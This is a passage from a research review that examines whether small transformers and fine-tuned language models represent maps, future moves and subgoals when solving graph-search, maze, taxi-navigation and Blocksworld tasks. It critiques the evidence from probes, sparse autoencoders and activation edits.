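| Current node | Distances of its edges from 3–4 | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–1: 2.00; 1–2: 1.71 | 2 |
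| 2 | 1–2: 1.71; 2–3: 0.29 | 3 |
| 3 | 2–3: 0.29; 3–4: 0.00 | 4 |

Each move is greedy, but the coordinates depend on the structure of the whole graph. If the network works this way, it uses information about distant parts of the graph without representing a route through them.

As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that one attention head in the second layer focuses on edges at the current node and another on edges at the target. Distances between the network's edge representations also correlate strongly with distances between the spectral coordinates (r = 0.92 in the four-head model). When run as an ordinary program, the method solves 99.32% of the test problems, almost the same share as the network.

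None of this shows that the network chooses its moves by these distances. The heads and the correlation are observations, and any useful map of the graph would probably place nearby edges close together. The match in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the program used as many eigenvectors as it needed to find the shortest path in each graph, which was one for about 80% of the graphs and more for the rest. Also, two different methods that are each right over 99% of the time will agree on nearly every problem.

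A more demanding test varied the network's width. A full representation of the line graph needs at least one dimension per edge, and a 10-node graph can have 45 edges, so Cohen and colleagues predicted that vectors with fewer than 45 dimensions would be too small. Networks with 64 or more dimensions learned the task, while one with 32 did not. The smaller network did learn it when graphs had at most 15 or 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35. These results support the idea that the network needs room for every edge, but other methods might need that room too. A causal test would move one edge's representation closer to those of the target's edges and check whether the network then chose that edge.

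### Larger graphs, larger models and written-out search

Even with good training data, search was hard to learn on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points (seeds) for each size. After 236 million examples, the share of networks that had learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Where at least one seed succeeded, the network was large enough to represent a solution, so its size doesn't explain why other seeds failed. Where every seed failed, we can't tell from this experiment whether the network was too small or needed more or better training.

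They then kept the maximum graph size at 31 vertices and trained models of widely different sizes, with four seeds each. The larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but they did not consistently need less training to get past it and solve the task. Adding parameters therefore did not solve the learning problem within the range tested. Networks with a causal mask and the position encoding common in current language models had the same difficulty.

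A network needs fewer layers when it writes out the search. In one experiment, the input contained a graph and part of a depth-first search, and the network had to predict the next vertex to visit. Three layers were enough at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall, because each example took more computation to process.

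In a second experiment, the researchers split each search step in two. The network first selected a visited vertex that still had an unvisited child, then named one of that vertex's unvisited children. Four-layer networks again had more difficulty as the graphs grew, and larger models did not learn more easily on graphs of up to 45 vertices. Both experiments gave the networks the correct search history, so they did not have to recover from their own mistakes. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training is unlikely to produce robust search in larger transformers, but they say that much larger models, or training that moves from easy to hard examples, might succeed.

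## Mazes: using a map and planning a route

A network can have an accurate internal map of a maze, representing which places connect, without having planned a route through it. A planned route represents the moves the network will make later, chosen to get from a specific start to a specific target.

The sample maze from tilmanr and colleagues shows how a test for a map would differ from a test for a planned route. At the fork in cell (2,1), the wrong branch leads to (3,1), which is separated from the target, (3,2), by a wall. To test for a map, a researcher could edit the activations so that they represent a connection between (3,1) and (3,2). A network that uses the map should then choose (3,1) and reach the target in two moves. To test for a planned route, the researcher would leave the connections alone and edit the activations so that they represent cells on the branch through (3,1)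 as the later cells of the path. A network that follows a stored route should then enter the dead end, even though its map has no connection from there to the target.

tilmanr and colleagues expected to find something like a planned route. In a maze without loops, one wrong turn at a fork makes the target unreachable unless the model turns back, so they thought the model would have to represent future states. They proposed training a probe for each cell to predict whether it lies on the future path. The maze experiments that followed have mostly tested for the map instead. The models in them must choose each move in a single forward pass, whereas recent multimodal models solve mazes by writing out paths step by step, according to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026).

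### Decoding a maze from one vector

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained two models on mazes written as text. The smaller model, hallway, had about 1.2 million parameters and was trained only on mazes without forks. The larger model, jirpy, had about 9.6 million parameters and was trained on mazes with forks.

On new 6×6 mazes with forks, jirpy wrote the exact shortest path 82.4% of the time. It reached the target in 99.2% of the mazes, but only 84.0% of its paths followed the maze's rules, so in at least 15% of the mazes it reached the target by breaking them, for example by passing through a wall. It was less accurate on the first move (86.7%) than on a random cell before the end of the path (99.2%), as we would expect if choosing a branch is harder than following one.

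The researchers looked for a map in the vector at the last token of the prompt. They trained a separate probe for each side of each cell to predict from this vector whether there was a wall. In jirpy, the probes worked best at layer 2 of 12, where they could reconstruct most of a maze from this single vector. Their average accuracy was above 90%, although some walls were easy to predict. On a 6×6 grid, 24 of the 144 probes are for the outer boundary, which always has a wall.

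The probes found no clear map in hallway, which had never needed to choose between branches. In jirpy, the map became easier to decode during the periods of training when performance improved most. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the model uses the map. Some of the many other models they trained solved mazes well even though the probes could not decode a map from them.

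In the hallway model, they found an attention head that mostly attends to the cells connected to the current one and ignores neighbours behind walls. This head could help the model stay on legal paths, but they did not ablate it. Spies and colleagues, an overlapping team, later reported that attempts to change the model's behaviour by editing the probed connections had not succeeded.

### Finding the connections with a sparse autoencoder

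Spies and colleagues trained two stronger models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. The models differ mainly in how they encode token order. Stan uses a separate learned vector for every position in the prompt, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which makes the attention between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. Stan solved 96.6% of new mazes and Terry 94.3%.

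In the text format, a connection is four tokens: a cell, a connector, another cell and a semicolon. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads, and all four of Terry's, attend from each semicolon to the two cells before it and copy information about them to the semicolon's position, so that one position holds the whole connection. The first layer of Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network joins the two ends of an edge in a similar way.

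One of Stan's three heads attends more to cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and the other two attend mostly to cells with an odd sum. Each connection joins two neighbouring cells, so it always has one cell of each kind.

To see how the models store these connections, Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation vector into simpler parts. A vector of 512 numbers can represent more than 512 different facts if each fact has its own direction and only a few are present at a time. The directions then overlap, so no single number in the vector stands for one fact. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It converts the vector x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

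f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a common version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared error keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to x, while the penalty λ Σ f_i pushes most features to zero. After training, each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. A researcher can change a feature's value in f, rebuild the vector and run the rest of the model on the result.

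Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels. Spies and colleagues used 2,048 features, four for each dimension of the vector. About 21 were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. When they replaced the vectors after the first layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the models behaved as before, so the features preserved the information the models used.

The features are unlabeled, so the researchers still had to find the ones that represent connections. For each possible connection, they trained a decision tree to predict from the features at a semicolon whether the tokens before it describe that connection. A decision tree is a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. One feature per connection was enough in Terry, but two were needed in Stan, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections.

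They checked these features against the attention heads by replacing a head's output at a semicolon with its average over 500 examples that lacked the connection. In Stan, the connection's feature changed most when they replaced the output of the head that favours cells of the relevant colour. This supports the view that these heads build the features, although it was harder to see how the heads in Terry divide the work.

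Spies and colleagues think Stan's shared feature explains why the earlier edits failed. In a model with learned positions, moving the activation along a single probe direction would disturb the shared feature as well as the specific one. Alternatively, the edits may have failed because the earlier probes read the map from the last token of the prompt, and a model that looks up connections at the semicolons might not use the copy at the end.

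### Adding and removing connections

The researchers added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They made the change at every semicolon, since a connection missing from the prompt has no semicolon of its own. They tried 200 examples for each connection and assessed the edits on mazes the model had solved beforehand. An edit succeeded if the model then acted as if the maze itself had changed.

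Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence. But adding is also the stronger edit, because an added connection is active at every semicolon, at its maximum value, while a real one is active at only one. Removing a connection's feature also leaves the two cells in the prompt, so later layers might still recover the connection from those tokens.

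In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked. We can conclude little from the failed removals, because Stan could not solve the mazes in that test even before the edit. Removing any connection from a maze without loops cuts it in two, so the researchers used mazes with an extra connection to remove. This gave Stan a longer list of connections than it had seen in training.

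Longer lists may cause trouble for Stan because its attention heads copy the wrong cells late in the prompt. In a 6×6 example, the heads attend to the correct cells up to about position 100. After that, they attend five and seven tokens back instead of one and three, so they copy cells from the previous connection. The successful additions avoid this problem because they give Stan an extra connection without lengthening the prompt. Terry's rotary encoding handles longer lists better, so Terry's removal results are easier to interpret.

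These experiments are good evidence that the models use an internal map, because an edit that merely damaged the computation would rarely make a model take the path that a particular new opening allows. But the edited features can't contain a planned route, because the models use causal masking and the semicolons come before the origin and the target in the prompt.

Any planning must therefore happen at later positions, and the edits don't show what happens there. The altered map stays in place throughout, so the model could compute a complete route before its first move or use the map again before every move.

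Some of the successful edits may still involve look-ahead. If adding the connection between (3,1) and (3,2) changes the model's choice at (2,1), the model has taken account of a connection that doesn't touch its current cell. Using a new connection that leads straight from the current cell to the target requires no look-ahead. Spies and colleagues do not separate their success rates by the distance between the current cell and the edited connection. Even if an edit changed the choice at a distant fork, the model could be using backward chaining, path merging or a comparison of distances. Spies and colleagues also mention other features that seem to help represent the path, which made the connection features harder to isolate, but they report no edits to these other features.

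### Marking the path before the query

In those prompts, the model reads the map before it reads the target. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) studies a transformer that can locate the goal before it reads its own position, so it can do some planning in advance.

One study trained small transformers to do in-context reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its parameters by trial and error to obtain more reward. Here the parameters stay fixed after training, and the model works out what to do from a record of exploration in its prompt. The record consists of memory tokens, each holding one move's starting state, action, resulting state and any reward. A final query token gives the current state, and the model must choose the best action.

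Fang and Rajan trained separate three-layer models for two kinds of environment: an open 5×5 grid with a reward in an unknown cell, and a tree maze with up to 127 states and a reward at one of the leaves. Every state appeared as a vector of random numbers, new in each test environment, so the models could not recognise places from training.

The researchers used integrated gradients to find out which memories influenced a choice. This method starts from an uninformative version of the input, gradually restores the real input, and adds up each token's effect on the output along the way. Memories near the current state and near the goal had a strong influence, but those in between had almost none. The researchers then blocked the query token's attention to all memories of a given state, one layer at a time. Both models could still choose correctly without attending to the intermediate states.

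Fang and Rajan conclude that the models do not plan a path at decision time, because doing so would require retrieving the states along the way. They propose a different method for each environment.

In the open grid, a model that represents its own position and the goal's needs only the angle between them to choose a direction. Probes could decode both the position and the angle by the second layer. Blocking the second layer's attention to memories near the current state or the goal hurt performance, but doing the same in the other two layers did not. This fits the proposal that the second layer computes the angle and the model then moves in that direction. The researchers did not change the represented angle to see whether the model would turn.

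An angle does not help in a tree. In the full tree of 127 states, only six states require a left or right turn, all of them on the path from the root to the reward. Almost everywhere else, the best action is to go back up to the parent. Fang and Rajan propose that the memory tokens exchange information and mark the moves on the path from root to reward, starting from the reward. In their account, the query token then attends to memories of its own state. If these are marked, the model can use them to choose between left and right, and otherwise it goes up.

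The evidence comes from restricting what the query token could attend to in the last layer. The model's output did not change when the token could attend only to memories of its own state, or only to those that also recorded moves along the marked path. The output got worse when the token could attend only to memories of its own state that lay off the path. Probes for the mark improved first near the goal and farthest from it, and later in between. Deciding whether a move in the middle belongs to the path requires combining more memories, so this timing is consistent with a mark that spreads through the record.

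If this account is right, the tree model looks ahead in the sense used here, because it computes which states lead to the reward and uses the result to choose its next action. The blocking experiment could not detect this, because the computation had already happened in the memory tokens before the query token attended to them. Fang and Rajan describe the method as different from both standard kinds of reinforcement learning, which rely either on learned values or on planning with a model of the environment. Their experiments changed which memories the query token could use, but not what those memories contained. A stronger test would transfer the mark to another branch and check whether the model then takes that branch.

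### Training on exploration and on shortest paths

A model's training examples may determine whether it forms a map at all. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained several models with the GPT-2 small architecture on walks through 4×4 grids. Each walk alternates cell names with directions such as NORTH, and the names change from grid to grid.

The exploration model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. The shortest-path model read a walk that visited each cell exactly once, then had to write a shortest path between two of the cells. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the shortest-path model on random walks of 10 to 50 steps, keeping shortest paths as the task.

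They then tested how long each model depended on the directions in its prompt. They set the activations of all direction tokens except the latest to zero at the input to a chosen layer, and left the cell names intact. If the model has already combined the directions into a map stored elsewhere, this should not hurt its performance.

In this test, the exploration model had to complete a loop by naming the cell where the walk began. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, its accuracy was close to zero when the researchers removed the directions in early layers, but 100% when they removed them at layer 8 or later. A probe for each cell's coordinates also did best at layer 8, where it explained about 93% of the variation. On a two-step loop, the model needed only the first two layers, apparently because it could reverse its last move.

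Accuracy recovered gradually in both models trained on shortest paths, with no such jump. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models work from the sequence of directions through all 12 layers and do not consolidate it into a map.

The exploration model also did better on larger grids, predicting a valid next step 98.3% of the time on 5×5 grids. The original shortest-path model was perfect on its training task but solved only 3.6% of problems that required crossing a 5×5 grid in a straight line, which is farther than any straight path on a 4×4 grid. Fine-tuning on random walks raised this to 78%, although the model still depended on the directions.

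The models performed different tasks in the ablation test, which weakens the comparison. Naming the last cell of a loop requires only the current position, but writing a shortest path also requires choosing moves. The exploration model was never given a goal, so the experiment doesn't show that it could use its map to plan a route. The shortest-path task also requires little look-ahead, because on an open grid every move that reduces the distance to the goal is correct.

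### A taxi model with an accurate map

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi rides that were random walks through Manhattan. This map is much larger, and each route has a destination. The model reads the origin, the destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn. The streets are the same in every ride, so the weights can store the map, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments with a fixed graph. The model's turns were legal 99% of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues pieced together a street map from the rides it generated, the result was incoherent. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the true map.

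Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's activations and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. Using the resulting directions, they identified the taxi's current location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections.

They tested whether the model uses this information by "teleporting" the taxi. They picked two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the destination but require different moves to get there. While the taxi was at X, they changed the activation h in layer 11 to

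h′ = h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. In 93% of 200 scenes, the model then made the move that would be correct at T. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of scenes when the researchers used random intersections instead.

This edit changes the model's position on the map but leaves the map unchanged. To check the streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection into the model's activations, gave the model a move, and looked for the intersection whose direction grew most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested.

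The model chooses among the legal moves using a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi travelled that way over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18.1°. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves remained legal, but the taxi's success rate on trips of 18 to 32 moves fell from 94% to 23%. A control edit of the same kind left the success rate at 94%.

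A compass direction doesn't specify any later turns, so it is not a planned route. A greedy rule that chooses the legal move pointing most nearly towards the goal would lead into the dead end at (3,1) in the sample maze, but most of Manhattan has few such traps. Beckmann and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that controls how much the taxi wanders. Changing it shortened the average successful ride from 3.72 to 1.26 times the length of the shortest path. Fairly direct routes through a street grid may therefore not require planning a sequence of turns, although these experiments don't rule out such planning.

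The model's map was accurate, but the model still made illegal moves because it sometimes lost track of its current intersection. It made an illegal move in 8.5% of the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map. Those rides had a median distance of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with nine in training. The directions that represent the 4,516 intersections overlap heavily. If the signal for the correct intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger than it, and the model may make a move that is legal only at that other intersection. Many of these mix-ups are harmless, since intersections with similar directions tend to allow the same moves.

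Illegal moves were most common when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, which almost never happened in training. Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harder test that repeatedly forced the taxi onto detours, the same correction raised the success rate only from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of the taxi's position therefore explains most of the illegal moves on ordinary test rides but probably only some of the failures after detours.

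Beckmann and colleagues also compared this model with others that had trained on more direct rides:

| Training rides | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where teleporting usually works | Median error when steering the compass | Test rides without an illegal move | Success with forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
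| Shortest paths with noise | 17.1% | 16.9% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |

All three models learned a compass that affects their moves, but only the one trained on random walks learned to locate itself accurately. The model trained on exact shortest paths was smaller than the other two, but size can't explain the whole gap, since the model trained on noisy shortest paths was as large as the random-walk model. These results agree with those of Baumgartner and colleagues on small grids. A model trained only on direct rides can often predict the next turn from the general direction of the destination, and its training data has few examples that require working out where it is after a wrong turn.

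## Blocksworld: stored future moves and subgoals

For a given set of blocks, Blocksworld has a fixed map of arrangements connected by moves. A transformer could learn which moves tend to lead to each goal and look them up. Or it could compute several moves for the current problem and hold the later ones in its activations while it outputs the first. It could also compute an intermediate arrangement as a subgoal and output moves towards it.

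### A lookup table for 73 arrangements

Wang and colleagues tested the lookup account in ALPINE, the fixed-graph study described earlier. They trained small transformers from scratch on Blocksworld with four blocks, which can stand in 73 arrangements. Each arrangement is a single token, so the model never has to interpret a description of the piles. It reads a starting arrangement and a target, then writes every arrangement along the way.

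For their theory, they simplified the transformer to one layer with a single head that always attends to the target. If the current node is i and the target is t, the probability that the next node is k is

P(k | i, t) = exp(M(i,k) + V(t,k)) / Σ_l exp(M(i,l) + V(t,l))

Training fills M with information about edges and V with information about which nodes lead to which targets. Suppose every entry is 5 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A neighbour of i that leads to t then scores 10, while a neighbour that doesn't lead to t, or a node that leads to t but isn't a neighbour of i, scores 5. The correct neighbour is therefore e^5, or about 148, times as likely as any one of these wrong nodes.

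The same equation explains why the model can't combine facts about reachability that it never saw together. The derivative of the training loss with respect to one entry of V is

∂Loss/∂V(t,k) = Σ_i [N(i,t) · P(k | i, t) − N(i,t,k)]

where N(i,t) counts how often a training path with target t moves on from i, and N(i,t,k) counts how many of those moves go to k. In the earlier example, the training paths were a→b→c and c→d→e. No path with target e ever moves to b, so N(i,e,b) is zero for every i and the derivative for V(e,b) is always positive. Gradient descent keeps lowering V(e,b), just as it would if b did not lead to e. Filling in the missing entry would make the model fit its training data less well.

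Transformers trained on random graphs behaved as the theory predicts. If a node led to a target but the training data never showed this, its average weight was almost the same as that of a node with no route to the target. Even models with six layers and six heads were usually less accurate on routes that join several training segments.

For Blocksworld, Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of all pairs of arrangements and tested on the rest. Accuracy was close to 100%, even with vectors of only 30 numbers, which shows that a lookup table is enough for this version of Blocksworld. But the result doesn't show that the model overcame the table's main weakness, because none of the test pairs required joining segments in the way that had caused errors on random graphs.

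The weights also reproduced a gap in the training data. Any arrangement of the blocks can lead to any other, but the training paths never passed through 24 of the 73 arrangements. These are apparently the 24 ways to stack all four blocks in one tower. The only move from a tower is to take the top block off, so a path that never repeats an arrangement can only start or end with a tower. The trained model had noticeably lower weights for these 24 as intermediate steps. It had learned which arrangements appear on the way to a target in its training data, rather than all those that can lead there.

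Wang and colleagues inspected weights and attention patterns but did not alter them to see whether the model's moves changed. However, their main Blocksworld model had only one layer and one attention head, so it could not trace a chain of moves in one forward pass and could do little more than a lookup.

### Probing two pretrained models for later moves

Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B on 567 Blocksworld problems and looked for stored future moves in both models. On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six steps, Llama-2 completed 61% of the plans correctly and Vicuna 63%. They then analysed 400 problems of this kind that the models had solved.

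For each step of these plans, the models had to predict only one missing word, as in "step 1: pick-up ___" or "step 2: stack white on-top-of ___". The prompt supplied the rest of the step and the correct answers to all earlier steps, so a mistake could not carry over into the next prediction. Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate steps, so a six-step plan moves three blocks.

Men and colleagues first traced where the model gets its answer for the next move. They decoded the attention output at the last token directly into a word, and in the middle layers, roughly 15 to 20, that word was often the answer. They also multiplied each attention weight by its effect on the loss to estimate how much information flowed from each part of the prompt, and the goal and the most recent steps scored high. These measurements concern only the next move, so they don't show whether the model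 has already worked out later ones.

Men and colleagues trained probes on the activations at each layer and each part of the prompt to predict the missing word in each of the six steps. They trained the probes on 320 of the 400 problems and tested them on the other 80. In Llama-2, the best probe at step 1 predicted the missing word in step 6 with an accuracy of 0.51. Accuracy was lower for distant steps than for near ones, and it rose as the plan approached the step being predicted. Men and colleagues conclude that the models store a few short-term future decisions when they plan successfully.

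An accuracy of 0.51 on 80 problems means about 41 correct answers. The margin of error from chance is about 11 percentage points either way, and picking the best of many probes tends to raise the figure. More importantly, the probe could have got some of these answers right even if the model had stored no plan.

### Controls for a plan that follows from the prompt

Each test problem has only one shortest plan, so the initial and goal states determine all six answers. Even a linear probe may therefore predict later steps from simple clues in the prompt, as it may with routes through a graph.

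The last block's destination is especially easy to guess, because the last move must put that block where the goal shows it. In an example from Men and colleagues, the goal has grey on black and red on blue, with green and white alone, and the last move puts grey on black. A classifier that guessed at random between black and blue, the two blocks with something on top, would be right half the time. One in six, the chance of guessing a colour at random, is therefore the wrong baseline, though the right one for six-step problems may differ from one half, since this example has only four steps.

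Men and colleagues report no control probes. Several would help to separate a stored plan from clues in the prompt:

- Train the same kind of classifier directly on the initial and goal states, or on activations from the model before fine-tuning. The probe's advantage over this baseline would show how much the fine-tuned model adds.
- Compare its accuracy with that of a probe at the tokens that describe the initial state. These come before the goal, so causal masking prevents them from containing a plan for reaching it.
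- Test on pairs of problems in which the simple clues suggest the same answer but the correct later steps differ.
- Include problems that the model gets wrong. If a probe at step 1 predicts the wrong colour that the model writes at step 5, it is probably reading the model's own plan. In the 400 solved problems, the model's plan and the correct plan are identical, so the probe's accuracy can't distinguish them.

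The rise in accuracy over time needs a control too. By step 5, the prompt contains four more correct answers than at step 1, so step 6 would be easier to predict even if the model had not planned it earlier.

Even a well-controlled probe would show only that the model stores later moves, not that it uses them. Men and colleagues intervened on their models, but not on the stored moves.

### Hiding earlier moves

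Their experiment tests how earlier moves affect later ones. At each step, they took the colour words in all the earlier moves and set the corresponding attention keys to zero in every layer. A key is the vector that a head compares with the current position to decide how much attention a token gets. They recorded the probability of the correct answer, restored the key for one earlier step, and measured the change:

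Impact(i, t) = P(correct answer at step t, only step i visible) − P(correct answer at step t, all earlier steps masked)

Restoring step 2 raised the probability of the correct answer at step 6 by 0.24, and restoring step 3 raised it at step 5 by 0.46. Men and colleagues argue that a greedy model's earlier decisions would contain nothing useful for much later ones, so they take the gains as causal evidence of look-ahead.

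A greedy planner also needs the earlier moves to work out where the blocks are now, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose white is on grey, black stands beside them, and the goal is a single pile with grey on black on white. The shortest plan moves white to the table, black onto white, and grey onto black. When the model reaches the third block, the initial state in the prompt is out of date. Even a model that plans only one move at a time would do better with access to the first two moves, which put white on the table and black on white. Hiding the words for those moves makes the current arrangement harder to work out, and revealing one of them restores part of that information.

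Earlier moves also narrow down later ones. A shortest plan never moves the same block twice in a row, so knowing which block the model picked up at step 3 rules out that block at step 5.

The experiment therefore shows that written moves help with later choices, but not that the model had planned those choices when it wrote the earlier moves. The size of the gains is also hard to interpret, because a zero key doesn't hide a token completely. It sets the token's attention score to zero, while hiding the token completely would require a score of minus infinity. A token whose score was below zero would gain attention from the masking.

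A test of look-ahead would have to check whether a later move affects an earlier choice, rather than the reverse. In the example with the white, grey and black blocks, a greedy planner would put white on black at once, because that achieves part of the goal. But this buries grey, so the planner would have to undo the move. Picking up white first makes sense only because grey has to move later.

Researchers could test this at the blank in "step 1: pick-up ___". They would find the part of the activations that represents grey's later move and replace it with its value from a problem in which grey can stay where it is. If the model uses this information, it should then pick up black. The replacement would have to leave the representation of the goal unchanged, since a new goal could change the first move without any look-ahead.

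Similar edits to other models have had very different effects, even when probes could decode the information beforehand. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes overwriting the directions in a Sudoku transformer that record which digits a row, column and box already contain. When the edit marked the model's preferred digit as already used, its top choice changed in 99% of cases. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a language model that had learned a game through reinforcement learning. Probes could decode whose turn it was, but steering along the probe's direction never made the model switch from one player's moves to the other's. Random directions of the same size did disrupt the output at extreme strengths, so this kind of edit could affect the model's computation. Both experiments edited information about the current state of a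 game rather than a planned move.

### Knowing which moves are legal

A model can encode a lot of information about Blocksworld and still plan badly. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a pretrained model with about nine billion parameters, to write complete plans. They argue that the fill-in-the-blank format used by Men and colleagues greatly simplifies the task. They fine-tuned each model on problems with three to five blocks, using one of three kinds of plan: random legal moves, random legal moves that never return to an earlier arrangement, or near-optimal plans from a standard planning program.

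The researchers stopped each plan at a random point and appended every possible next action, legal or not. From the middle layers onwards, a linear probe on the activations separated legal from illegal actions with F1 scores of about 1.0. The models had learned this distinction even though their training plans contained only legal actions.

Other probes were used to predict the arrangement of the blocks. They predicted perfectly whether the robot arm was empty, but were much less accurate at predicting which block was on which. Part of the difference may come from the labels, since the arm is empty about half the time, while one particular block is rarely on top of another particular block.

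Emami and colleagues also checked the models' output probabilities, by counting how often every legal action ranked above every illegal one:

| Training plans | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | All legal actions ranked first | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Plans with only legal actions, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97% | 80% | 0% | 72% |
| Random, no repeated arrangements | 99% | 36% | 53% | 53% |
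| Near-optimal | 100% | 9% | 59% | 64% |

The models trained on near-optimal plans solved every familiar problem but almost never ranked the legal actions correctly. They gave nearly all the probability to one action, so the order of the rest meant little. A good planner only needs to find one good move and doesn't have to spread probability over every legal one.

The models trained on random plans show the opposite pattern. They ranked legal actions best on familiar problems, and 72% of their plans for six blocks contained only legal actions, but none of those plans reached the goal. Their training plans were short, which probably made longer problems harder for them. Beckmann and colleagues similarly distinguish making legal turns from travelling towards a destination in the taxi model, where the two depend on different internal resources.

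With ten blocks, none of the three groups reached the goal in more than 6% of problems. The probe for legal actions still worked well on problems with six to ten blocks, so the models still encoded which actions were legal even when their plans failed. Emami and colleagues did not intervene on any of these representations, and they acknowledge that the models may not use them for planning.

In small transformers, researchers have tested this causally. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, extended the ALPINE setup by training models to write a special abort token after an illegal move. To do so, a model has to look up the previous node p and the current node i as a pair. Adding a separate score for each can't work in general. If p→i and q→j are edges but p→j and q→i are not, the two legal moves have the same total score as the two illegal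 ones:

[f(p) + g(i)] + [f(q) + g(j)] = [f(p) + g(j)] + [f(q) + g(i)]

No threshold can then separate the two legal moves from the two illegal ones. In the one-layer solution that Feng and colleagues construct, attention retrieves the list of nodes that p leads to, and the MLP checks whether i is on it.

Six trained models, each tested on its own graph of 300 nodes, received a correct path with an illegal move added. They gave the abort token a probability of 98.7%. Removing attention to the previous node in both heads reduced this to 0.8%. Replacing only the previous node with one that made the moves legal reduced it to 0.1%, and removing the MLP's output reduced it to zero. The models use what they learned about the graph's edges to check a move already made, which requires looking back one step but no look-ahead.

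Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers to recognise which actions are possible after a given sequence. They then extracted accurate, explicit rules from the networks, stating what each action requires and changes, and gave the rules to an ordinary planning program. This program, rather than the transformer, did all the planning, and it could solve problems with new starting states and goals.

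### Subgoals

An explicit subgoal representation would be a part of the activations that encodes an intermediate arrangement the model's moves work toward on the way to the final goal. It should persist until the model reaches that arrangement, then change to encode the next subgoal. If researchers replace it with a different subgoal while leaving the final goal and the current arrangement unchanged, the model's moves should lead toward the new subgoal. The starting nodes at the tree network's register tokens don't qualify, because the network selects them before it processes the goal.

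The Tower of Hanoi would suit such a test. The player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. A natural subgoal is to get all the smaller disks onto the spare peg, so that the largest can move to the target.

With three disks on peg A and the target at peg C, the subgoal is to have the two smaller disks on B. The first move therefore takes the smallest disk to C, so that the middle one can go to B. If researchers changed the subgoal to having the two smaller disks on C, the first move should take the smallest disk to B instead. Random damage would be unlikely to produce this specific change consistently.

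There appears to be no published causal test of look-ahead in a small transformer trained on Blocksworld or the Tower of Hanoi, so there is little evidence for hidden subgoals in these tasks. Some systems use explicit subgoals. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) describes AlphaNPI, which solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks in every test. It called a program to move the smaller disks, so the subgoal is visible in the call. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), a language model writes out the remaining Blocksworld problem after each move and receives this text as its next prompt. Editing the text would show how the model follows written instructions, but not whether it forms subgoals in its activations.

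The closest experiment used a grid world. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer from scratch to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured cells in a set order while avoiding walls. Each subgoal was a pair of cells to visit one after the other. The training data did not include the agents' goals, so the model had to infer them from the agents' movements. Linear probes decoded the current subgoal with growing confidence as the agent moved, and they worked better in deeper layers, up to about the fourth.

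The researchers then tried to control the model by changing its activations in the middle layers:

e ← e + U_g e

Here e is the activation vector and U_g is a matrix for subgoal g. The researchers trained each U_g to make the model produce actions that lead to g, and kept the model's own weights fixed. When they switched the matrices on in the right order, the model completed sequences of subgoals that were longer than any in its training data and in new orders, with a high success rate. Sampling actions without the matrices had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of completing such a sequence.

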